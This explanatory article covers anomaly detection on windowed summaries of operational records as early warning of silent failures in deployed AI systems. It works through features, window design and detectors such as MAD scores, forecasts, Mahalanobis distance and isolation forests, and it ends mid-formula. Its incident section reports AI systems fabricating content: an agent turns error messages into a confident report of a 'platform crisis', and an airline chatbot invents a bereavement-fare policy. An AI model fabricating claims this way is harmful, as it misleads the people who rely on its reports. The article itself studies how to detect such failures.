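# Anomaly detection on summarised operational data as early warning of failures in deployed AI systems

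## Why can a deployed AI system fail without raising an error?

Anomaly detection on summarised operational data monitors an AI system after its release. Software reduces the system's records to a few numbers for each short period, compares them with numbers from normal operation, and flags unusual periods for a person to review. Engineers apply it to prediction models, such as one that scores loan applications, and to systems built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. Some of these LLM systems are agents, which are programs that use an LLM to plan steps, call tools such as a search engine or a database, and act on the results.

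The method exists because AI systems can fail while ordinary server monitoring shows nothing wrong. Server monitoring tracks whether a service is up, how long requests take and how many end in an error code. These figures can reveal a crashed program or an overloaded machine, but they don't show whether an answer is true. The model's own computation doesn't check this either. A model is a function fitted to data, and it returns an output in the expected format for any input in the expected format. If a data feed starts to deliver incomes in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, a credit model still returns a score between 0 and 1, just as quickly as before. Likewise, a chatbot returns sentences whether or not they are true. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy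 that did not exist. Server monitoring would count a conversation like that as a success. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

A *silent failure* is one that produces no error message and leaves the system apparently working. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes the general pattern, in which the system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates.

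Failures that raise no error are hard to catch by comparing outputs with actual outcomes, because those outcomes tend to become known late or not at all. A lender learns only after months or years whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A fraud model that blocks a payment also removes the evidence that would have shown whether the payment was fraudulent. Fifteen of the sources in the review report this problem. For language models there is often no reference answer, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Operators therefore rely on indirect signs, such as answers that suddenly grow longer or tool calls that fail more often than they did last week.

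### Silent failures on record

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac. The agent uses eight language-model providers and sends results to Wu, its owner, over WhatsApp and Discord. It had 4,286 unit tests, which each check one piece of code, and 827 other rule checks. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 incidents reached live operation and continued for a period in which every automatic indicator showed no problem. Each incident ended in a full written analysis of its causes.

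One of these failures began with a malformed character in a web text, which cut a request short. The system's own software returned an error message, and a logging function wrote that message into the channel that carried the data. A second model call, instructed to find common themes in some 290 notes, received error messages in its input and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The owner received it as a routine digest. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for this behaviour, in which an error turns into a believable story.

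In another incident, the agent saved a note that a task was complete in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The agent used the file for notes, but the surrounding software reserves it for control. If the file contains any text, the software instructs the model to reply with only an acknowledgement code when nothing needs attention. A later component strips that code from outgoing messages, so for 13 hours every message from the user got an empty reply, even though every component worked as designed.

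The longest undetected failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk failed because macOS denied scheduled processes access to it. macOS also denied access to the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the diagnosis software recorded the empty result as normal.

These cases would have shown up very differently in summary numbers. A count of delivered characters per hour would have dropped to zero in the 13-hour case. The invented crisis arrived as an ordinary digest, so the evidence of it was upstream, in the failed requests. A detector that learned what was normal from the 60 days of failed backups would have treated the fault as normal.

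Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice. In eight, somebody had left out an operational step or the diagnostic tools did not work. In five, a layer of software suppressed the error or removed the information about its cause, and in four the code relied on a false assumption about its surroundings. Four more were fabrications like the platform crisis, and one came from a quirk of the operating environment. Wu reports that the failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage. A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures. Unit tests discovered almost none, partly because a failure that a test had caught would not have entered the collection.

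A retrospective audit of 15 of the incidents found that the rule checks already in place would have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the cause lay in a dimension that no check had ever covered. This is the main argument for anomaly detection, which does not require anyone to specify the failure in advance. Someone still has to choose what to measure, though, and a poor choice would again leave failures undetected.

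The study is limited to one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with the AI assistant that had helped build the system and write the paper, and no independent annotator checked the result. The study omits failures that were still silent in June, so failures may go unnoticed for longer than it reports. The cases show that such failures happen even when thousands of tests pass, but not how often they happen in other systems.

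Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press, and rated 19 of them (53%) as silent. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, and the median time to detect one was two hours, so ordinary monitoring works well for these. All five evaluation failures, in which the measurement itself was at fault, were silent, with a median detection time of 720 hours. The sample is skewed toward severe incidents because those are more likely to reach a court, and groups of four or five are too small to give reliable percentages.

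In the case from Bajaj that best fits this method, a language-model pipeline begins to produce longer responses, which use up storage and make users wait. Every response is valid, and no alert covers output length. The team notices three weeks later, while going through a backlog of support tickets. Bajaj calls this case a composite of several enterprise deployments, and all six incidents in its class are synthetic. The paper also describes that class inconsistently, as "100% silent" in the abstract and "delayed" in the body. The case is a fair illustration of how a system can fail without triggering an alert, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

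The paper distinguishes two kinds of blindness to a failure. Blindness is *incidental* when the available records would have revealed the failure if someone had measured the right thing, such as output length. It is *structural* when no function of the available records separates the failing system from a healthy one. Summaries of operational data can fix only incidental blindness.

### The terms, and how to measure a detector

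*Operational data* are a running system's records of inputs, outputs, scores, tool calls, errors, timings and user reactions. A *window* is a stretch of time, or a run of requests or steps, over which software summarises those records. Each number in the summary is a *feature*. If an assistant makes 240 tool calls between nine and ten o'clock and 12 of them fail, the failure share for that window is 12/240, or 0.05.

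Whether 0.05 is high depends on the *baseline*, the description of normal behaviour the detector has learned from past windows. If the share was between 0.01 and 0.03 on earlier mornings, the detector may score this window as an *anomaly*, a window unlike the baseline, whether or not it contains a failure. If the share stays near 0.05 permanently, perhaps because a supplier changed its interface, this is *drift*, a lasting change in the data a system receives or in how it behaves, whether or not it is harmful.

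To judge a detector, someone has to find out afterwards which windows really contained a failure. Let TP be the number of failing windows that the detector flagged and FN the number it missed. Let FP be the number of healthy windows that it flagged and TN the number it rightly left alone. Then

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

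The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy windows that the detector flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that raise an alarm. Tests on agents often count whole runs instead of windows.

When failures are rare, a detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still have very poor precision. Suppose 8 of the 1,008 hourly windows in a six-week period contain a failure. A detector that flags 6 of those 8 has a recall of 0.75. If it also flags 50 of the 1,000 healthy windows, its false-alarm rate is only 0.05, but only 6 of its 56 alarms are correct, a precision of about 0.11. The operator gets more than one false alarm a day.

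Adding features can make this worse. If a team monitors 20 independent features, and each falls outside its usual range in 1% of healthy windows, the chance that at least one does so in a given healthy window is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

All three measures depend on the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen healthy case, with ties counting half:

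$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_{\text{fail}}>S_{\text{healthy}})+\tfrac12\,P(S_{\text{fail}}=S_{\text{healthy}}).$$

The example has 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 pairs of one failing and one healthy window. If the failing window scores higher in 7,200 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.9. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every failing window scores higher than every healthy one. AUROC doesn't account for how rare failures are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

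### Unusual, failed, harmful

An anomaly score is direct evidence only that a window of data differs from the baseline. People often also infer that something has failed and that harm is coming, but each of those conclusions needs other evidence.

Many windows of data look unusual even though the system is working properly. A public holiday changes what customers ask, and a new model version may write shorter answers that users prefer. Naveed and colleagues list separating real shifts from seasonal variation, batch effects and noise among the field's open problems. They also note that a change in a model's predictions can be detected without knowing the true outcomes, but does not establish that the predictions have got worse. A window can also look normal during a failure, because a fault that affects one customer in ten thousand barely changes an hourly average. A person has to inspect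 the outputs or wait for the outcomes to establish that the system has failed.

A wrong answer may do no harm if the reader spots it. An alarm is a warning of harm only if it comes before the harm, with enough time to act. The time between the alarm and the harm is the lead time. In Wu's 13-hour incident, the damage began with the first blank reply. An hourly check on reply length could have cut the silence to about an hour. That would have been useful as fast detection, but the alarm would still have come after the harm began.

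### The chain, and its place among ways of monitoring

Software summarises each window of operational data as a row of features. A detector scores the row against the baseline and groups consecutive abnormal windows into one *episode*, so a fault lasting five hours counts once. An *attribution* then divides the score among the features, which might show that failed tool calls account for most of it. Engineers stop reading alarms when many of them are empty, so filters discard signals that are uninformative or misleading. The remaining signals go to a person as *alerts*.

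In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made an early call for anomaly detectors that also explain what they flag. Practice still lags behind this proposal. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, the most common detection techniques are thresholds on a metric, distances between distributions, fixed rules, and language models that judge outputs. Windowed anomaly detection builds on the first two. Attribution is much rarer, both for detection and for tracing causes, even though more sources (31) name the difficulty of locating a fault than any other challenge.

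For language-model systems, the main alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads outputs and rates their quality or safety. A judge can detect that a paragraph is false, which character counts can't, but it can also fail. Wu ran a judge every day, and it found real regressions, including a fabrication, but it also reported that a complete text had been cut off. It therefore seems better to use both approaches than to choose between them.

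The NIST report by Rao and colleagues draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It distinguishes six purposes of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Anomaly detection on operational data mainly serves functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended. For this purpose, Rao and colleagues found no settled way to set baselines or to decide which deviations should trigger a review. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

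There is little evidence that monitoring works in live use. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and 9 report an evaluation in live production. Most of the material on generative AI consists of vendors' claims.

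## How are operational records turned into windowed summaries?

If a failure leaves a window's features unchanged, no detector can find it. The choice of features and window length therefore limits which failures can be detected later.

### What to summarise

For each numeric input to a prediction model, software can compute the mean, the standard deviation, the share of missing values and a few quantiles, such as the 95th percentile, which is the value that 95% of the records do not exceed. Meta and LinkedIn both compute daily statistics of this kind. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's system, which covers datasets with tens of thousands of input columns. For each column and each day, the system stores the share of non-missing values, the mean, the standard deviation, the approximate number of distinct values, the share taken by the most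 frequent value, and a measure of how much the day's distribution differs from the previous day's.

These numbers respond to different faults. If a logging bug leaves a column empty, the share of non-missing values drops. If the bug instead fills the column with −1, nothing is missing, but the most frequent value suddenly accounts for almost every record. The mean is less dependable because a few extreme values can move it while the model's predictions stay just as good. Shankar and colleagues found that the share of non-missing values worked best of the single statistics they tried, and they suspect this is why.

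Software can summarise a model's scores in the same way, for instance as the share of loan applications that score above the approval line. For a language model, typical output features are the length in tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes) and the share of requests it refuses. A narrower feature can be far more sensitive to a particular fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a faulty server configuration made Claude, its language model, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A few such characters barely change the average length of an answer, but the share of English answers that contain them is normally close to zero, so even a small rise stands out. If that share rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, a service with 1,200 requests an hour produces about six cases an hour instead of one every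 eight hours. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process after the bug.

Output length can also change on purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude less wordy. It withdrew the instruction four days later because, combined with other changes to the instructions, it had made Claude's code worse. A chart of output length would have shown the intended drop in length but not the decline in code quality.

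Agents also leave a record of the steps they take. From this, software can calculate the number of steps per task, the share of tool calls that fail, and how often an agent repeats a call. Tests on agents have relied on features like these, which describe how the agent worked but not whether it succeeded. Creadore and Woakz point out in *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026) that an agent may choose the right tool, receive a normal status from it and still not do what the user asked.

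Creadore and Woakz also show how wrong a timing feature can be. They audited 8,843 records of tool calls from an agent system called Praxa. The 99th percentile of the recorded durations was 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, or almost 25 days, which is the largest number the database field can hold. For calls that the client program had abandoned, the field contained the age of the record instead of the working time, and the database capped that age at the maximum. These capped values made up 121 of the 8,395 recorded durations, or 1.4%, so they accounted for all of the slowest 1%. Among calls that the server had completed, the 99th percentile was about 38 seconds.

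Another 448 records had no duration. Those calls may all have been fast or all slow, so the share of calls that finish within five seconds is uncertain by 448/8,843, or about five percentage points. A timing feature therefore needs a written definition and a count of missing values. Features that measure token use have a similar weakness. In one trial at Praxa, compacting the agent's input appeared to cut token use by 94%, but the reduction was 47% once Creadore and Woakz included the call that triggered the compaction.

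Ratings, complaints and requests for a human are the records that most directly reflect quality, but they are scarce, and the customers who leave ratings may not be representative. When users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025, Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month.

### A case from instant payments

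Porcelli (2025), in *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection*, builds a complete summary from only four features. The study monitors TIPS, a European system that settles instant payments between banks. TIPS is not an AI model, but the study's method of building features from message counts and durations would also work for an agent.

Each payment passes through three phases. TIPS first checks the order, reserves the money and forwards the order to the payee's bank. It then waits for that bank to reply. Finally, it settles the payment and notifies both banks. Porcelli computes the length of each phase from the timestamps of the messages at its start and end. Software groups the settled payments into one-second windows and describes each window by the average length of each phase and the number of payments. A rise in the length of the first or third phase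 suggests a fault inside TIPS, while a rise in the waiting time alone suggests a fault outside it.

On 11 August 2023 a fault at a network provider affected most of the participating banks for about 15 minutes. The waiting time rose from under one second to more than ten, the number of settled payments fell by 79%, and the two internal durations stayed steady. Specialists later confirmed the cause. According to Porcelli, ordinary infrastructure monitoring produces no alert for such incidents because every component inside the system works normally.

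Porcelli also disturbed a test copy of TIPS in four ways. Seven minutes of mild internal stress lengthened both internal durations but did not change the payment count, so the features showed a slowdown that had not yet reduced the number of payments. Stress on several internal components reduced the count as well, slightly in a five-minute test with moderate load and much more in a 21-minute test with severe load. Disturbances at outside banks lengthened the waiting time but not the internal durations, and slightly reduced the count.

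One real incident and four staged ones are thin evidence, and Porcelli reports peak anomaly scores without a false-alarm rate. The method also gives no advance notice when all connections break at once. The average duration covers only settled payments, so a payment that times out shows only as a drop in the count.

For an agent, the equivalent durations would be the model's computing time and its waiting time for each tool. The count carries over less well, because an answered request may contain a wrong answer, whereas a settled payment has done what it was supposed to do.

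### Fixed, sliding and per-run windows

TIPS handles so many payments that a one-second window contains enough to average. A support agent with 1,200 requests an hour receives one every three seconds on average, so most one-second windows would be empty.

A window has a length $L$ and a stride $h$, which is the time from the start of one window to the start of the next. In the notation used here, the definition in *Cyber Dynamics I* (2026), a paper on network traffic, is

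$$W_k=[\,kh,\;kh+L\,).$$

If $h=L$, the windows are fixed and don't overlap, as with one row for each clock hour. If $h<L$, they slide and overlap. With hour-long windows that advance by ten minutes, a fault that starts at 9:05 first affects a row at 9:10 instead of 10:00, although that row also covers 55 minutes from before the fault. Each record then counts in six windows, so consecutive rows are no longer independent, and one short fault can make about six of them abnormal.

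*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), which concerns industrial systems, uses windows of 60 time steps with a stride of 30. It summarises each sensor by its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, range and change from the first step to the last. The change preserves a trend that the mean would hide. For testing, a window counts as abnormal if more than 5% of its steps (at least four of the 60) fall within an attack. Any test by window needs such a threshold, and the measured recall and false-alarm rate depend on its value.

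Summaries over short windows show brief faults sooner, but they fluctuate more because they contain fewer records. On wind-turbine data, *Trans GAN-WT* (2026) reports the best combination of precision and recall at a window size of 30, with worse results for smaller and larger windows. That size is a poor guide for other systems, because the best length depends on how long faults last and how many records arrive.

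Software can combine short windows into longer ones if it has stored the right summaries. Hourly counts and sums can be added to get daily totals, but averaging 24 hourly 95th percentiles does not give the day's 95th percentile. The pipeline in *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics* (2019) therefore stores a histogram of page-loading times for each part of the data and merges the histograms before computing a quantile.

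For agents, a window can also be a whole run or a few steps within one. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) uses windows within runs for robots. Each window starts one time step after the last, and none crosses from one run into the next. Windows based on single runs can reveal a bad run that an hourly average would hide, possibly while the run is still going. But one run provides few data points, and some features, such as the share of customers who end up with a human, can only be computed across many runs. The baseline can also come from the run itself. A hardware-monitoring tool in *Seeing is believing* (2025) uses the first five windows as its baseline, so a fault present from the start would count as normal.

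### Daily and weekly cycles

What people ask an AI system varies with the time of day and the date. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. On desktop computers, work and career replaced technology as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, and conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day.

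Such shifts also change the features, because tasks differ in length. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports an average of 1.05 turns for greetings and small talk and 1.35 for translation, with longer conversations about learning and advice. A Saturday with fewer translations and more advice would raise the average number of turns even if the system had no fault.

One remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each hour of the week, so that the detector compares 3 p.m. on a Tuesday with earlier Tuesdays at 3 p.m. This requires 168 baselines, and each gains only one value a week, so after two months it would have eight or nine. Operators can give each baseline more values by merging hours that behave alike, such as all weekday afternoons, but the comparison is then less exact.

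Shankar and colleagues instead compare each day with the seven days before it. For a statistic $Q$ on day $t$, with $\overline{Q}_7$ and $s_7$ the mean and standard deviation over those seven days, the normalised value is

$$\widetilde{Q}(t)=\frac{Q(t)-\overline{Q}_7(t)}{s_7(t)}.$$

Every seven-day window contains five weekdays and two weekend days, so the mean doesn't swing between weekdays and weekends, but the standard deviation includes the difference between them. If a service receives 1,200 requests an hour on weekdays and 600 at weekends, the seven-day mean is about 1,029 and the standard deviation about 271. A Monday with only 900 requests an hour would be less than half a standard deviation below the mean. Neither baseline is likely to contain a day like Black Friday, which is one reason Shankar and colleagues keep each day's summary separate instead of merging the past into one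 average.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a shop runs a support agent that handles about 1,200 requests an hour, and one hour looks suspect. Each request is one task, such as finding an order or starting a refund. From past hours, the shop has a baseline median for each feature and a spread, which is the typical size of an hour's deviation from that median.

| Feature | Baseline median | Baseline spread | Suspect hour | Standardised deviation |
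|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,200 | 200 | 1,250 | +0.25 |
| Steps per task | 4.0 | 0.25 | 5.5 | +6 |
| Tool-error share | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 2.5% | +1 |
| Output length (tokens) | 310 | 20 | 300 | −0.5 |
| Hand-over to humans | 8% | 1 point | 11% | +3 |
| Positive ratings | 80% | 10 points | 60% | −2 |

The last column puts all six features on one scale. For feature $j$, with value $x_j$, median $m_j$ and spread $s_j$, it is

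$$z_j=\frac{x_j-m_j}{s_j}.$$

Steps per task stand out at six spreads above the median. Positive ratings fell by 20 percentage points, but only about 15 customers an hour leave a rating, so the fall amounts to nine satisfied customers instead of twelve. With 15 ratings, chance alone produces a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/15}\approx0.10$, which accounts for the whole baseline spread. Hand-overs rose by only three percentage points, but across 1,250 requests that means about 38 more customers needed a human.

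An average of 5.5 steps can result from quite different events. Every task may have taken one and a half extra steps, or a quarter of the tasks may have taken six extra steps while the rest ran as usual. Unlike the mean, a high quantile of the step count would distinguish these cases.

### What averaging hides

A serious fault can disappear in an hourly average if it affects few requests. Suppose that a window contains $n$ independent requests, and that some measure of a single request, such as its number of steps, has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A fault then shifts this measure by $\Delta$ in a share $f$ of the requests. The window's mean shifts by $f\Delta$. By chance alone the mean varies with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the fault moves it by

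$$z=\frac{f\Delta}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{f\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

standard errors. Take $f=2\%$ and $\Delta=3\sigma$, which is a large change for the customers concerned. With 1,200 requests, $z=0.02\times3\times\sqrt{1200}\approx2.1$. Healthy hours deviate that far in one direction or the other nearly once a day. If the software pools ten hours, $n$ is 12,000 and $z$ is about 6.6, which chance would practically never produce.

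Pooling delays detection, since the evidence takes ten hours to accumulate. A fault half as common needs four times as many requests to reach the same $z$. Pooling also helps only if the fault lasts. If the fault ends after one hour, it affects 0.2% of the requests in the ten-hour window, and $z$ falls to about 0.7.

Even for a lasting fault, 6.6 is optimistic. The formula treats the underlying mean as constant, but real hours differ from one another. If the underlying mean varies between hours with standard deviation $\tau$, a single hour gives

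$$z=\frac{f\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2/n+\tau^2}},$$

which can never exceed $f\Delta/\tau$, however many requests arrive. In the shop's case, suppose that single tasks vary by $\sigma=3$ steps. Chance then explains a standard error of only 0.09 steps, yet the hourly spread is 0.25. The remainder, a $\tau$ of about 0.23, comes from real differences such as a changed mix of questions. The 2% fault adds $0.02\times9=0.18$ steps to the mean, so in one hour it amounts to 0.7 spreads and not 2.1. Ten pooled hours raise this to about 2.3 if the hours vary independently. If one cause, say a sales campaign, affects all ten hours alike, the figure stays below 0.8.

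One of the Claude bugs of 2025 shows why volume alone doesn't solve the problem. The bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server, and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic serves millions of users, so it had plenty of requests to measure. But the bug may have changed each answer only slightly on the measures in use, since Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

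Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users received repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong server type. The formula is for independent requests, and 1,200 requests clustered like this carry less information than 1,200 independent ones.

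### Splitting by user group or task

A fault concentrated in one group is easier to see when that group has its own row. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies on monitoring machine-learning models, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) note that failures often occur in a small part of the input data and don't show up in overall metrics. For example, in spring 2026 three changes at Anthropic each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and the company reports that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

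Let a group make up a share $g$ of all requests, and let every affected request fall within it. Inside the group, the affected share rises to $f/g$ while the number of requests falls to $gn$, so that

$$z_{\text{group}}=\frac{(f/g)\,\Delta\sqrt{gn}}{\sigma}=\frac{z}{\sqrt{g}}.$$

If refunds are 10% of the shop's requests and the 2% fault affects only refunds, one hour contains 120 refund requests, of which 20% are faulty. The deviation after one hour is about 6.6 standard errors, the same as with ten pooled hours. Splitting by task also removes some of the variation between hours, because a change in the mix of tasks no longer moves the average within each task.

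Splitting the records into groups makes a fault harder to detect if it is spread evenly over all of them. Each group then has the same affected share but only a tenth of the requests, so $z$ drops from 2.1 to 0.7. Splitting also adds features that can trigger false alarms by chance. Six features for each of ten tasks make 60, which raises the chance of a false alarm from the 18% calculated earlier for 20 independent features to about 45%.

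Splitting a summary by group can show where something changed but not why. Leest and colleagues give the example of a sudden drop in page visits from younger users, which might come from an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a corrupted data feed.

Splitting records into small groups can leave too few in each to summarise reliably. If the shop's 15 hourly ratings were divided among ten tasks, each task would have only one or two. In its comparison of conversation lengths, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* leaves out topics with fewer than 100 conversations because their averages would be unstable. With the same minimum, the shop could summarise refund requests hourly, since it receives 120 an hour, but a task with 30 requests an hour would need windows of about four hours.

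## How does a detector decide that a window is abnormal?

A detector converts a window's row of features into one number, the anomaly score, and flags the window if the score passes a threshold. It usually has to do this without examples of past failures. *A Survey of Time Series Anomaly Detection Methods in the AIOps Domain* (Zhong, Fan and colleagues, 2023), which reviews monitoring for internet services, points out that these services produce too much data for people to label by hand, and that new metrics often have no labelled history. Without such examples, the detector can only compare the window with the baseline, and methods differ in what that baseline contains.

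### One feature against its own past

The simplest score is the standardised deviation $z_j$ from the shop's table. Its spread usually comes from the median absolute deviation (MAD). Software takes the distance of every past value from the median $m$, and the MAD is the median of those distances. The score of a new value $x$ is then

$$M=\frac{0.6745\,(x-m)}{\text{MAD}}.$$

The constant puts $M$ on the same scale as standard deviations when the data follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Iglewicz and Hoaglin, in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, suggest treating points with values of $M$ beyond 3.5 as outliers, though many monitoring rules use 3.

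The median and the MAD are safer than the mean and the standard deviation because, as *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* explains, extreme values hardly affect them. Suppose that on nine Tuesdays at 3 p.m. the shop's agent averaged 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 9.0 steps per task. The 9.0 is abnormal, but it inflates the mean to 4.51 and the standard deviation to 1.70. It lies only 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a limit of 3 would miss it. The limit would miss even a value of 900, because none of $n$ values can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ standard deviations from their own mean, which is 2.67 for nine values. The median is 4.0 and the MAD is 0.2, so $M$ for the 9.0 is 16.9.

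For normally distributed data, a limit of 3 standard deviations in either direction gives one false alarm in about 370 observations, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software vendor's guide to control charts. With hourly windows, that is about one false alarm every 15 days. If the shop applies the rule to six independent features, it gets a false alarm about every two and a half days.

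The rule assumes that healthy values cluster fairly evenly around the median. Error shares often don't, because they are close to zero and can only deviate far upwards. If more than half of the past values are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula fails. This would happen with the share of English answers that contain Thai characters, which is zero in most hours, so a rule based on counts suits that feature better. The MAD rule also checks each feature separately, so it misses unusual combinations.

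### A forecast with upper and lower bounds

A forecast replaces the fixed median with an expected value for each window. In the notation of Zhong and colleagues, the detector flags the value $x_t$ if it differs from the forecast $\hat x_t$ by more than a multiple $\lambda$ of a standard deviation:

$$|x_t-\hat x_t|>\lambda\sigma.$$

The bounds are $\hat x_t-\lambda\sigma$ and $\hat x_t+\lambda\sigma$. The rule finds values that are extreme overall if $\sigma$ is computed from the whole series, and also values that are unusual only for their surroundings if $\sigma$ is computed from neighbouring windows. The survey defines the local version using windows on both sides of $t$, but a live monitor has only the earlier ones.

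The forecast can come from a large neural network or from a weighted sum of the last few values. Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, use the weighted sum

$$\hat x_t=w_0+w_1x_{t-1}+\dots+w_px_{t-p}$$

and take the squared forecast error as the score. A standard least-squares formula gives the weights in one calculation, with no gradual training. They show that this score is equivalent to looking for values with a low probability given the last $p$ values, provided that the series belongs to a broad class of stable random processes (stationary Gaussian processes).

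A forecast makes the start of a fault easier to detect but can hide the fault if it persists. Suppose the shop's steps per task have a median of 4.0 and a spread of 0.25, and each hour resembles the one before, so that a good forecast is $\hat x_t=4.0+0.8\,(x_{t-1}-4.0)$. Forecast errors in healthy hours then have a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.15$. A fault raises the average to 5.5 and keeps it there. In the first hour, the value is 1.5 steps above the forecast, which is 10 standard deviations, compared with 6 spreads for the simple rule. But the next forecast is based on the faulty hour, so it rises to 5.2. The error shrinks to 0.3 steps, or 2 standard deviations, and the fault no longer triggers the rule. A slow deterioration may never trigger it. Operators can avoid this by keeping flagged values out of the forecast's input, or by forecasting from the same hour in earlier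 weeks.

### Features that move together

In healthy hours, the number of steps per task and the share of hand-overs to humans tend to rise together, because difficult questions take longer and more often need a person. Suppose their correlation $\rho$ is 0.6. An hour in which both are high is then less surprising than an hour in which one is high and the other low. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account. For a row of standardised deviations $z$ and the matrix $R$ of correlations between features in healthy windows, the squared distance is

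$$D^2=z^{\top}R^{-1}z,$$

which for two features becomes

$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If healthy deviations follow a joint normal distribution, $D^2$ for two features exceeds 13.8 in only one healthy window in a thousand.

| Hour | Steps | Hand-overs | $D^2$ if uncorrelated | $D^2$ with $\rho=0.6$ | Above 13.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy with hard questions | +2 | +2 | 8 | 5 | No |
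| Longer work, fewer hand-overs | +2 | −2 | 8 | 20 | Yes |
| Suspect hour | +6 | +3 | 45 | 36.6 | Yes |

In the hour with fewer hand-overs, the agent needed 4.5 steps per task instead of 4.0, and handed over 6% of requests instead of 8%. Neither feature alone passes a limit of 3, but the score for the two together is $(4+4.8+4)/0.64=20$. The agent is working longer while handing over fewer requests, so it may be stuck on ones that it would normally pass on. The correlation lowers the suspect hour's score from 45 to 36.6, because a rise in steps partly explains the rise in hand-overs, but the score remains far above the cut-off.

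Healthy hours vary more in some directions than in others. The variance is $1+\rho=1.6$ along the diagonal where both features rise or fall together, and $1-\rho=0.4$ along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. The two hours with deviations of 2 are both at a squared distance of 8 from the centre. Dividing by the variance in each hour's direction gives 5 for the hour whose features deviate together and 20 for the hour whose features deviate in opposite directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions for any number of features, and many detectors are built on it.

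*Distance approximation using Isolation Forests* (2019) notes that the Mahalanobis distance works best when features have only linear relationships and all healthy windows form one cluster. If weekdays and weekends form separate clusters, the overall centre can fall in the empty space between them, and an abnormal window there gets a low score. The number of correlations also grows with the number of features, from 15 for the shop's six features to 1,770 for the 60 it would have after splitting by task. Six weeks of hourly windows is too little data to estimate them all reliably.

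Extra features can also hide an odd combination. With all six features, the 99.9% cut-off rises to 22.5. If the other four are exactly at their medians and uncorrelated with the rest, the hour with fewer hand-overs still scores 20, which is now below the cut-off. The suspect hour would score about 42, still above it.

### Isolation forest

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a window from the others. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced the method, and *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2020) sets out its steps. The software draws a random sample of $n$ past windows and picks a feature at random. It then picks a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample, and splits the windows at that value. It repeats this within each part until every window is alone or the tree reaches a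 depth limit of $\log_2 n$, rounded up. It builds each additional tree the same way from a new sample. Weka's *IsolationForest* implementation builds 100 trees from samples of 256 windows by default.

To score a window $x$, the software passes it down every tree and counts the cuts on its path, $h(x)$. An unusual window should end up alone after few cuts. With $E[h(x)]$ as the average over all trees, the score is

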